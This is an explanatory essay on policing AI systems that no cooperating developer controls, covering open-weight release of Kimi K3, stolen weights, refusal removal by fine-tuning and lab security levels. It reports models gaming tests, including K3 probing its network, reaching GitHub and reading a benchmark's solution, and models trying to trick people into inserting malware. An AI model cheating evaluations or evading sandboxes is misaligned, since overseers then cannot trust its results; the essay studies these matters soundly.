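# Policing AI systems that no cooperating developer controls

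## What testing, weight modification and internal readout require, and whom they miss

Policing an AI system means finding out that it has done harm, working out who runs it, and stopping it. When the system runs on its developer's servers, most of this work falls to the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can test a model before release, retrain it when it misbehaves and cut off a customer who abuses it. But a model is also a file, so it can be copied and run elsewhere. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and thieves may copy others. The person who then runs the model may be a fraudster or someone who is not paying attention. For policing purposes, a rogue AI is a system that acts harmfully while no one who is able and willing to control it does so, whether or not a person directs it.

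The developer trains a model and the operator runs it, and the two may be different parties. A cooperating developer tests its models, alters them and reads their internal activity, and it acts on what it finds. These three model-level controls are powerful, and they are why some researchers think AI will be easier to keep in line than people. All three require access to the model and someone who decides to use that access.

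### Weights, and three ways to control a model through them

The file consists of weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has billions of them. To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the weights, suitable computers and some ordinary software can run, copy and alter the model.

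Testing means running the model on chosen tasks and recording what it does, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or whether it helps write a scam letter when asked. Anyone who can send the model a prompt can do this. Finding the worst a model can do takes more than prompting, because an ability may stay hidden until someone switches off the filters or trains the model a little further. Test results can prevent harm only if the developer acts on them by delaying the release, adding a safeguard or retraining the model.

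An outsider must also be able to trust the result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models while they run, found that no commercial provider that offers test reports signs them in a way a third party could verify. Readers therefore have to rely on the honesty of whoever writes the report. A party with something to hide can skip the test, submit a different model from the one it uses, or publish only favorable results.

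Weight modification reopens training. The holder of the weights collects examples of the behaviour it wants, computes a loss $L$ that measures how far the model's output falls from those examples, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size. Enough repetitions of this update can teach a model to refuse requests for malware or to comply with them, since the formula is the same for any behaviour. Qi and colleagues, on whose result Ansari relies, demonstrated that further training can disable a model's safety behaviour. The method requires either the weights themselves or a provider that lets customers retrain a model on its servers. It also changes only the copy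 being trained. A developer that discovers a fault can correct the model on its own servers, but a copy on a stranger's disk stays the same unless the stranger chooses to install the correction.

Internal readout means inferring what a model represents or intends from the numbers that pass through it as it works, which engineers call activations. One method starts by recording activations during normal use, and computes their average $\mu$ and the way they vary together, $\Sigma$. It then measures how far a new activation $h$ lies from the usual cloud:

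$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

A large $d$ indicates that something unusual is happening, but not what it is. Ansari cites LatentAudit, a research system that uses this distance to check in real time whether a model's output is faithful, and notes that none of the four big providers in the survey offers customers this kind of monitoring. Several do show customers the model's written reasoning, in full or in summary. This is easier to read than activations but less reliable, because models sometimes write reasoning that does not match the computation behind the answer. Of the three controls, activation readout requires the most. Someone must hold the weights, run software that monitors the computation in real time, and be ready to halt the model when that software raises an alarm. An operator can leave out the monitoring software or retrain the model until its reasoning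 is no longer legible.

### The argument that AI is easier to control than people

In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that these controls are grounds for optimism. They compare training a model with raising a child. Adults set an example, reward and punish, with no guarantee that any of it will work, because nobody can open a brain and calculate which connections to change. A model's developer can inspect every weight and use an algorithm to compute the adjustment that produces the wanted behaviour. The developer can also run an experiment, reset the model and repeat the experiment with one thing changed, whereas a human subject remembers the first round. Belrose and Pope conclude that even superhuman AI will stay "much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future". They add that each controllable generation can help to control the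 next, so the process could go on indefinitely. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Critics doubted internal readout more than weight modification. *AI Is Easy to Control* calls AI systems "white boxes", but a post titled *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* objects that having the weights is far from understanding what happens in them, and that research on this is slow. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, writes that if a model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, explaining why it did not answer "banana" might take decades, whereas the designers of an airplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain the fault soon. He also doubts that resets help with a future system that keeps learning while it works, since its weights would change as soon as it read the morning newspaper.

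Belrose replied in the comments on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* that experimenters can let the system learn during the experiment and see what happens. More generally, she holds that the argument covers a very wide range of systems, so long as developers shape them by optimising the weights directly and not by reward and punishment. This seems right in that a developer can change a behaviour without being able to explain it. But a developer who cannot explain the change can confirm it only by testing, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

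Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Many people take them as proof that AI is hard to control, but Belrose and Pope reply in their essay that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". A commenter defends them by arguing that a human performs the jailbreak, so a human is still in control. That is true, but this human is not the one who trained the model to refuse. Testing, retraining and internal readout likewise give power over a model to whoever holds the weights, and they protect the public only if that holder cooperates.

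Byrnes grants, for the sake of argument, that controlling AI has an easy technical solution, but points out that such a solution could exist "but people don't use it". Some will want money or victory in a war, and will think that a system which single-mindedly pursues that goal is the best way to get it. Others will think it wrong to build minds that only obey, and a few will want to see what happens. Byrnes's argument about AI takeover also needs assumptions about whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand, but the more modest claim that some holders of capable models will not apply the controls does not.

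### Four situations that the controls do not cover

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer may have tested it carefully and trained it to refuse to help with crimes, but after publication the developer can't recall or correct the copies, and each new holder decides whether to keep the refusals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an example from 2026. Schneier, a writer on computer security, says in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that it rivals its American competitors in performance. He also says that such a model cannot have guardrails, though strictly it can ship with them and whoever runs it can remove them.

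A developer whose model weights are stolen never agreed to release the model. It may have relied on protections on its servers, such as filters and usage logs, which a thief does not get by copying the weights. The developer may not even know that there is a copy to look for, since a thief does not disclose it.

Criminal operators mean to do harm, so a well-behaved model is an obstacle to them. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, imagines a team of AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a browser) built to rob bank customers. One agent scans social media for susceptible people, another wins their trust, another extracts their passwords and another moves the money. These agents work as their operator intended. Campedelli expects small, cheap models to bring such schemes within reach of mid-level criminal groups and even individuals.

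Careless operators give an agent powerful tools and then do not watch it. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* calls it "spectacularly negligent" to equip an agent for hacking and let it run for days with no attempt to monitor it. Even professional testers have had trouble. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted against real people and organisations during its tests, including by trying to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. Both models came from cooperating developers, and the operator was a government body set up to study such risks. Operators with less skill and interest would presumably notice less of this behaviour.

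These situations overlap. "Open" and "stolen" describe how a copy left its developer, while "criminal" and "careless" describe who runs it, so a criminal may well be running a stolen model. Whether the operator is criminal or careless matters for enforcement, because a careless company usually has a name, an address and something to lose in court, while a criminal takes care to keep all of these out of reach.

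### Where a rule can take hold

In discussing people who retrain a model to misuse it, Ansari distinguishes three levels at which a rule such as "do not help to break into computers" can operate. The first is the model itself, which can be trained to refuse. The second is the software that runs the model, which can, for example, check each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones, or run the agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage. The third is the provider or the infrastructure around it, which can apply a separate filter, limit each account or suspend a customer.

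Changing the weights can remove the trained habit of refusing. It does not touch the checks in the surrounding software, unless the adversary runs that software too. Account limits and suspension hold out longer still, and fail only against someone who also controls the platform on which the model runs. Applied to four kinds of adversary, the distinction gives this:

| Adversary | Rule inside the model | Rule in the software that runs it | Rule at the provider or infrastructure |
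|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | In place, though jailbreaks may get round it | In place | In place |
| Customer who retrains a model on the provider's servers | Removable | In place | In place |
| Operator who runs the weights on rented computers | Removable | Removable | No model provider; the company renting out the computers can still cut the customer off |
| Operator who runs the weights on their own computers | Removable | Removable | None over the machine itself |

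Ansari also rated all twenty mechanisms against adversaries with low, medium and high resources. Against users of somebody else's service, thirteen were adequate at low resources, six at medium and three at high. Against the deployer, the party that runs the model and serves it to others, nine were adequate at low resources, two at medium and none at high. The two that remain adequate at medium resources both rely on cryptography: one proves what is running inside a protected part of a computer, and the other signs an agent's actions so that tampering can be detected. The rest mostly fail because a better-equipped deployer can move to its own machines. These ratings are one author's judgements, and a second rater rechecked only the readiness scores of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five. The individual numbers should therefore carry little weight, but the drop from user to deployer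 is more reliable because it follows from who controls the machine.

The taxonomy doesn't fully support Schneier's claim that attempts to control AI by limiting access, restricting exports or mandating kill switches "are all futile", because an operator who rents computers still depends on a company that can refuse service. The claim is closest to true for a model on a private machine with no network supervisor, where Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all" and resorts to governing the chips. Even then, an agent that attacks somebody else's computer has to act outside the private machine, and the victim may notice.

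### The work of police, and theories of crime

Once the controls inside a model are gone, the remaining methods look more like police work. Police cannot alter a person's brain either, so they act from outside. We can ask whether each part of their work carries over to AI.

Detection is learning that an offence has happened, from a victim, a log file or an alarm. Attribution is establishing which system did it and who runs that system. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other, so investigators may recognise a model from its typical behaviour without knowing whose computer it ran on. Jurisdiction is the legal authority of a court or police force over the people and machines involved, which AI spreads across countries. Ansari observes that a request may come from one country and go to a company based in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third on chips from a manufacturer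 based in a fourth.

Deterrence prevents offences by threatening punishment. It can work on an operator who expects to be caught and minds the penalty. The intrusion into a Medicare portal raises the separate question of whether it could work on an AI system. Incapacitation prevents offences by taking away the offender's ability to act. For a person this usually means prison, while for an AI system it means closing accounts, seizing servers or deleting weights. An AI system is harder to incapacitate than a person because deleting one copy of a model leaves every other copy able to run.

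Criminologists have only begun to ask whether their theories of human offending apply to AI agents. Campedelli examines two theories that crime is learned from other people. Edwin Sutherland proposed differential association theory in 1939, arguing that people turn to crime when those around them give them more reasons to break the law than to keep it. Social learning theory, which Ronald Akers and colleagues set out in 1979, adds imitation and the effects of reward and punishment. Campedelli considers both useful starting points for AI agents that learn from one another, but thinks they may need significant adaptation. Agents feel no guilt or empathy that might hold them back. They could imitate each other far faster, and in far greater numbers, than people do. An offence could also attract them because it serves the goal they are optimising, even if no other agent has influenced them.

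He has a further reason for doubting that machines will simply behave like people. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and he uses a formal illustration to show that, without enough human text, this could make models behave less like us over successive generations. The illustration shows a possibility in a model of training and does not draw on observations of agents committing crimes. He also says it is far from settled whether machines have anything like the intentions that theories of human crime presuppose. He writes about offences that arise between agents, including ones that no person planned, rather than about the policing of AI in general, and he does not examine deterrence or incapacitation as such. Theories of human crime still apply in the ordinary way to a fraudster who directs an agent, because the fraudster is a human offender.

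Campedelli doubts that the institutions, training and equipment developed for cybercrime will be enough to police AI systems. He suggests using AI systems to police other AI systems and intervene when their behaviour crosses a set threshold. As a precedent, he cites security software that already stops malicious programs faster than a person could. The threshold is hard to define because harmful behaviour in an opaque system may not look anomalous, and a system with powers to watch and intervene could itself be abused. He expects the first effects in fraud and computer intrusion, which need no physical body. Robbery and assault would also require robots, or military machines that criminals obtain, as they have obtained guns and explosives.

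## Kimi K3: a model anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's servers, where the company could filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion weights and a download size of 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants its permissions free of charge to "any person" who obtains a copy. Moonshot also published tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

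The company followed the same steps with K3.1 Pro, which it built on K3, in the autumn. Customers could use it from late October, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the weights followed on Wednesday, 4 November. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives the date as 5 November, because it was already the next day in Beijing. This time Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing it.

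### What testers found before the weights came out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 while it was only a hosted model. They published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Moonshot released the weights four days later.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and asks it to write exploits, programs that use the flaws to carry out an attack. K3 scored 32% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for this kind of work in June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running commands of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

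The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into and cross. The attack has 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the attacker, so a real company with working security would be harder to attack.

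K3 was thus well behind the leaders. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, and the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal, the difference between K3 and a filtered American model is therefore smaller than the difference in scores, and may even favour K3. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, also got past the refusals of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July. Mindgard did not establish whether the information they then gave would work.

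### The August report that K3 had cheated

In August, Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported that K3 had cheated on a test of defensive security skills. Frontier had built the test environment with Inspect, free software from AISI, and expected it to keep the model off the internet. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, traces the model's internet access to a list of permitted websites meant for installing software. The list included GitHub, a code-sharing site where the benchmark's files were available. K3 checked its network connection, found that it could reach GitHub but not most other sites, downloaded the files and read the solution.

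Some coverage wrongly blamed AISI. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* described the environment as the institute's. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI rejected this. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that whoever uses Inspect has to configure it. Frontier answered that it had not intentionally allowed internet access. That may be true, but Frontier ran the test, and a model can get out more easily through a connection Frontier left open than by breaking through a barrier.

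In The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concludes from the incident that K3 lacks the guardrails of its American rivals and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The incident doesn't show that, because K3 attacked no outside system and looking up an answer takes little skill. AISI and CAISI had measured K3's hacking skill directly and found it middling. Cheating also isn't unique to K3. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its security evaluations at least some of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

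Frontier's better argument was that K3 was already public. By August, members of the public had downloaded it to their own computers. By contrast, the American models that had recently left their test environments were unreleased, or their testers had lowered the safeguards on purpose, so their developers could still retrain them before anyone else used them.

### Which controls survive publication

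A developer has the most options before it releases a model's weights, because afterward whoever has a copy controls that copy. It chooses the training data, then trains the model to refuse certain requests. Next it can commission a full-access audit, as UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls it, in which auditors get the weights and retrain the model to find the worst a malicious user could do with it. The developer can also release the model in stages, first hosted and then as a download, as Moonshot did, and watch for problems in between. Or it can keep the weights private.

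| Control | Who can apply it before publication | Who can apply it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Moonshot | Moonshot, for its next model only |
| Training refusals | Moonshot | Any holder, who can also train them away |
| Testing for the worst case | Moonshot and testers it admits | Anyone able to run the weights, but a bad result changes no existing copy |
| Filters, logs and account bans | Moonshot | Moonshot and other hosting companies, each on its own servers |
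| Stopping downloads | Moonshot, by not publishing | Moonshot and Hugging Face, for the pages they control |
| Correcting a fault | Moonshot, for every user at once | Each holder, by installing a new version |

The last row explains why a developer can't recall a flawed model. When a carmaker finds a fault in its brakes, it can write to the registered owners. Moonshot has no list of who holds K3, because people can copy the files from one another and a self-run copy works without contacting the company. Moonshot therefore can't tell who is running these copies or what for, and it has no logs of their use to give to the police. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a fix reaches only the holders who adopt it.

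A correction to an earlier Kimi model shows how fixes reach downloaded copies. The changelog in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) records that on 29 January the company removed a default instruction that could cause unexpected behaviour and fixed an error in the template that formats conversations. Anyone who downloaded the files again got the repairs, but people who had the old files and did not read the changelog kept the error. Users had good reason to want these harmless faults fixed, whereas a criminal who learns that a new version is worse at hacking will have a strong incentive to keep the old one.

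Taking down the original download page helps only partly. AISI advises that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement may end demand for the old one sooner. But another Hugging Face account has already posted a copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and K3's weights, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists as 96 files, could spread in the same way. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely.

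Developers can also hide a watermark in a model's weights so that investigators who find a copy can tell which model it descends from. AISI compares this to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, and adds that someone who makes an effort can get around it. The watermark also identifies only the model, not who is running it.

Licences are another possible restraint, but a weak one. The terms for K3.1 Pro let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Metro Libre lists two conditions, both for large businesses: a company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to the model needs a separate agreement, and very large products have to display the model's name. A licence could also forbid crime, but a fraudster who ignores criminal law is unlikely to respect a contract. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served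 Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

### Refusing and not knowing

Only controls built into the weights travel with a copy of the model, so it matters how hard they are to remove. A model that has read a great deal about breaking into computers can be trained to refuse to help with it, but it keeps the knowledge. Someone can remove the refusal with a little more training, which teaches the model to respond differently to requests it already understands. AISI writes that a few dozen examples can undo even the current methods designed to resist such tampering, within minutes.

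A model that was never trained on the material, by contrast, may comply with every request and still give useless answers. Anyone who wants it to have the ability must train it further, which means collecting the right material, paying for the computing and knowing whether the result is any good.

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, built a way to measure how much a developer is relying on refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compare a model as its developer released it with the same model after they have stripped its safeguards. For each version they estimate what they call effective dangerous capability, $E$:

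$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The test has nearly 4,000 questions, which models seldom refuse because they are harmless in themselves. The dangerous requests come from a new set of 1,111, of which 516 concern cyber attacks, 312 chemical weapons and 283 biological weapons.

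As a hypothetical example, suppose a large model gets 80% of the test right and complies with 10% of dangerous requests. Its $E$ is 0.08, which looks reassuring. If stripping the safeguards raises compliance to 90% without changing the model's knowledge, $E$ rises to 0.72, a gap of 0.64. A small model with the same compliance rates that gets only 40% of the test right goes from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32. The large model's gap is twice as big because its safeguards were blocking access to more knowledge.

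The experiments covered ten models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards in two ways: they retrained models on examples of compliance (51 of them in one set), and they edited the weights to remove the pattern of activity associated with refusing. The gap was wider in larger models. The toolkit also covers cases where a well-meaning user retrains a model on harmless examples and unknowingly weakens its refusals.

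The measure is rough. Picking the right answer out of four is very different from carrying out an attack, a model that guesses scores about 25%, and another AI model judges whether each response complies. The largest model in the study had about a seventh as many weights as K3. I trust the direction of the result more than any single value because it has a simple explanation, which is that larger models know more and refusals hide what they know.

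So a developer that tests only the version it plans to release learns the smaller of the two numbers. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked for signs that the big open-weight developers had tested other versions too. As far as they could tell, Meta and Alibaba had tested their models with the safeguards in place, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had reported no safety evaluations.

The best evidence that filtering lasts longer comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI. The researchers removed harmful material from a model's training data, then tried to train the dangerous ability back in. By AISI's summary, filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting this than defences added after training, and it did little harm to the model's other abilities. AISI regards filtering and full-access audits as the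 two most important techniques for open-weight models. AISI helped produce the study, though it says that Anthropic found something similar. It also acknowledges that filters make mistakes across billions of pages and that careless filtering can spoil the rest of the data.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is a test of this approach on a model near the frontier. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. K3.1 Pro still solved 81.0% of the problems on the company's own benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Its failure rate was therefore twice as high, at 19% rather than 9.5%, but it did better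 than K3. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

The reduction also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot filtered the data for "mid-training", which follows a model's first and longest round of training, and filtered the trial-and-error stage. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it presumably inherited what K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot withheld further training on hacking, which is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The two scores also compare the versions as Moonshot trained them. They don't measure how much of the difference a determined user could erase with more training, which is what matters once the weights are public.

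Hacking may be hard to filter out of training data in any case. Repairing a program and attacking it both require finding the flaw, so a model that is excellent at programming will keep some hacking skill. An agent can also look up what it was never taught, as K3 did on GitHub.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, it kept to this. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, against 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 32% that AISI and CAISI gave K3 came from a separate evaluation, so the two Kimi scores do not show how much the models improved. But Moonshot's limit rises whenever a closed developer produces a better hacking model, which allows Moonshot to publish a better one too, without the filters and account checks that the closed model has.

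### The case for open weights

There are good reasons to publish a strong model, even though publication is irreversible and the built-in controls are so weak. One is that publication helps research on control. Researchers outside the big companies can examine a model's activations, or check a developer's claims about its safety, only if they can run the model themselves. *Deep Ignorance* and the Safety Gap Toolkit are examples of this work.

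Open models are also useful because people can run them locally. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to a company abroad, and a village school may not have reliable internet. Speakers of a small language can adapt an open model themselves when no large developer would do it for them. K3 is too big for any ordinary computer, but smaller open models can run on one.

Open-weight models have already helped defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards got in the way. It used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A victim's request for help studying malicious code can look much like an attacker's request, so safeguards that block attackers can also block victims.

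The argument governments hear most is about competition. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) warns that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate comes from A16Z, which invests in start-ups, but the point about cost doesn't depend on the exact number.

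Tse and colleagues accept all these benefits but still want developers to be more cautious with open weights than with hosted models. Their framework, published in November 2026, is by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2. The participation of an open-weight developer gives it some credibility. The framework proposes that developers who intend to release a model's weights take extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability, because they can't use filters or account bans to reduce the risk later. Developers would also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would add to those people's abilities and how well society could cope.

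The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts outside anyone's direction, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That reasoning seems hasty, because open weights remove the provider who could switch a model off, even if they don't make the model more likely to misbehave.

### Does restricting release miss the point?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that the debate over release focuses on the wrong problem. He sees the main vulnerability as the ease of removing a model's refusals with a little further training, which affects closed models too. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Keeping weights private would therefore not fix the problem where a provider sells retraining. Gomes adds that European law doesn't address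 it either, because people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes almost no computing.

The experiment shows that both kinds of model share the fault, but not that the consequences are the same. OpenAI receives the customer's examples and runs the retrained model on its own machines, so it can screen the examples, test the model, monitor how the customer uses it and delete it. When researchers report a vulnerability, OpenAI can also change the service for everyone. Nobody can do these things to a copy of K3 on a private computer. Restricting release therefore matters because it affects whether anyone can still act after the refusals are gone.

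Gomes's second argument, which I find stronger, is that if governments restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, users will turn to unofficial copies and foreign providers, where regulators see even less. His evidence is indirect. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips out of the United States, and a survey of 302 security managers in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion would outweigh the effect of keeping a particular dangerous model private. The argument works best against banning models that are already out, because a ban on K3 would take it away from British firms while criminals kept using it.

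Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case whether to publish a model that is still only on its developer's servers. The more capable the model, the more evidence of safety its developer would have to produce before publishing it, with partial or restricted access as intermediate steps. Such a rule needs a government that can enforce it on the developer, which for Moonshot is China. In October 2026, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that help find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and it is unclear whether the rules would cover a general-purpose model that is good at both tasks.

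## Leaked and stolen weights: LLaMA in 2023 and the copying disputes of 2026

Moonshot published Kimi K3 on purpose. Three years earlier Meta, the owner of Facebook, had tried to share its language model LLaMA with researchers only. After Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, researchers could apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case and allowed only non-commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly online.

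The link led to a torrent. Everyone who downloads a file this way also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for the model. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines.

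Meta responded with takedown requests under American copyright law, but these could only get websites to remove files or links, and LLaMA stayed in circulation. Later that year, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

Takedown requests might work better against a bigger model. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights, points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a legal demand. The smallest version of LLaMA could run on a home computer, but today's strongest models can't, so a thief would probably need to own a lot of hardware or rent it from a company that could cut off the service.

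### What a thief gains and what the developer loses

Whoever steals a model's weights gets most of the value of a very expensive training run without paying for it, but still needs computers and engineers to run the model.

When a model's weights are leaked or stolen, the developer can neither see how the copies are used nor control them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some customers had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so because Claude runs under its supervision. If the same people had been using a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no logs to search, no accounts to close and no way to correct the model or shut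 it down.

The three model-level controls, however, pass to the thief. The thief can test which crimes the model is good at and monitor its activations for signs that it is not doing what the thief wants. Belrose and Pope argue that AI is easier to control than people, and this would then be true for the thief.

A thief is in much the same technical position as someone who has downloaded K3, but a very different legal one. Anyone may legally hold K3, so police have to wait until somebody does harm with it, but knowingly holding stolen weights may itself be an offence and gives investigators grounds to seize them. There may also be fewer copies to find, because a company or an intelligence service that had stolen a valuable model would want to keep it from rivals, whereas the person who leaked LLaMA gave it to everybody.

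### How well the leading laboratories protect their weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, working with the American research institute RAND, sorted attackers into five classes by the most capable operation they can mount, and defined a security level to match each class. They also identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each is for each class, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company that one of the co-authors runs.

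| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort against whoever is easy to attack |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as a dishonest employee |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading hacking institutions, mostly state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Even level 5 does not guarantee security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write down the level's requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations by attackers whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known.

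In the latest account, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' protections, said that neither had fully reached level 3 and that both were far below what it would take to keep out China.

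In reply, Anthropic accepts that it must invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, while OpenAI says it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them. Better security would slow both companies down. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* lists what a higher level of security usually requires: disconnecting systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers around the world and letting fewer employees near the weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

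If the Financial Times is right, the two companies can keep out most criminals but not a determined state. A fraudster would then be more likely to get a stolen frontier model after a government lost control of its copy than by breaking into a laboratory.

By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. LLaMA is the closest case, but Meta had already given the files to outsiders, one of whom presumably passed them on. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a developer may not notice a theft and a state that succeeded would have strong reason to keep it secret.

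### Copying a model through its answers

Most accusations of "theft" between AI companies in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, saves the answers and uses them as ordinary training examples to teach another model to produce similar ones. This does not involve taking the strong model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

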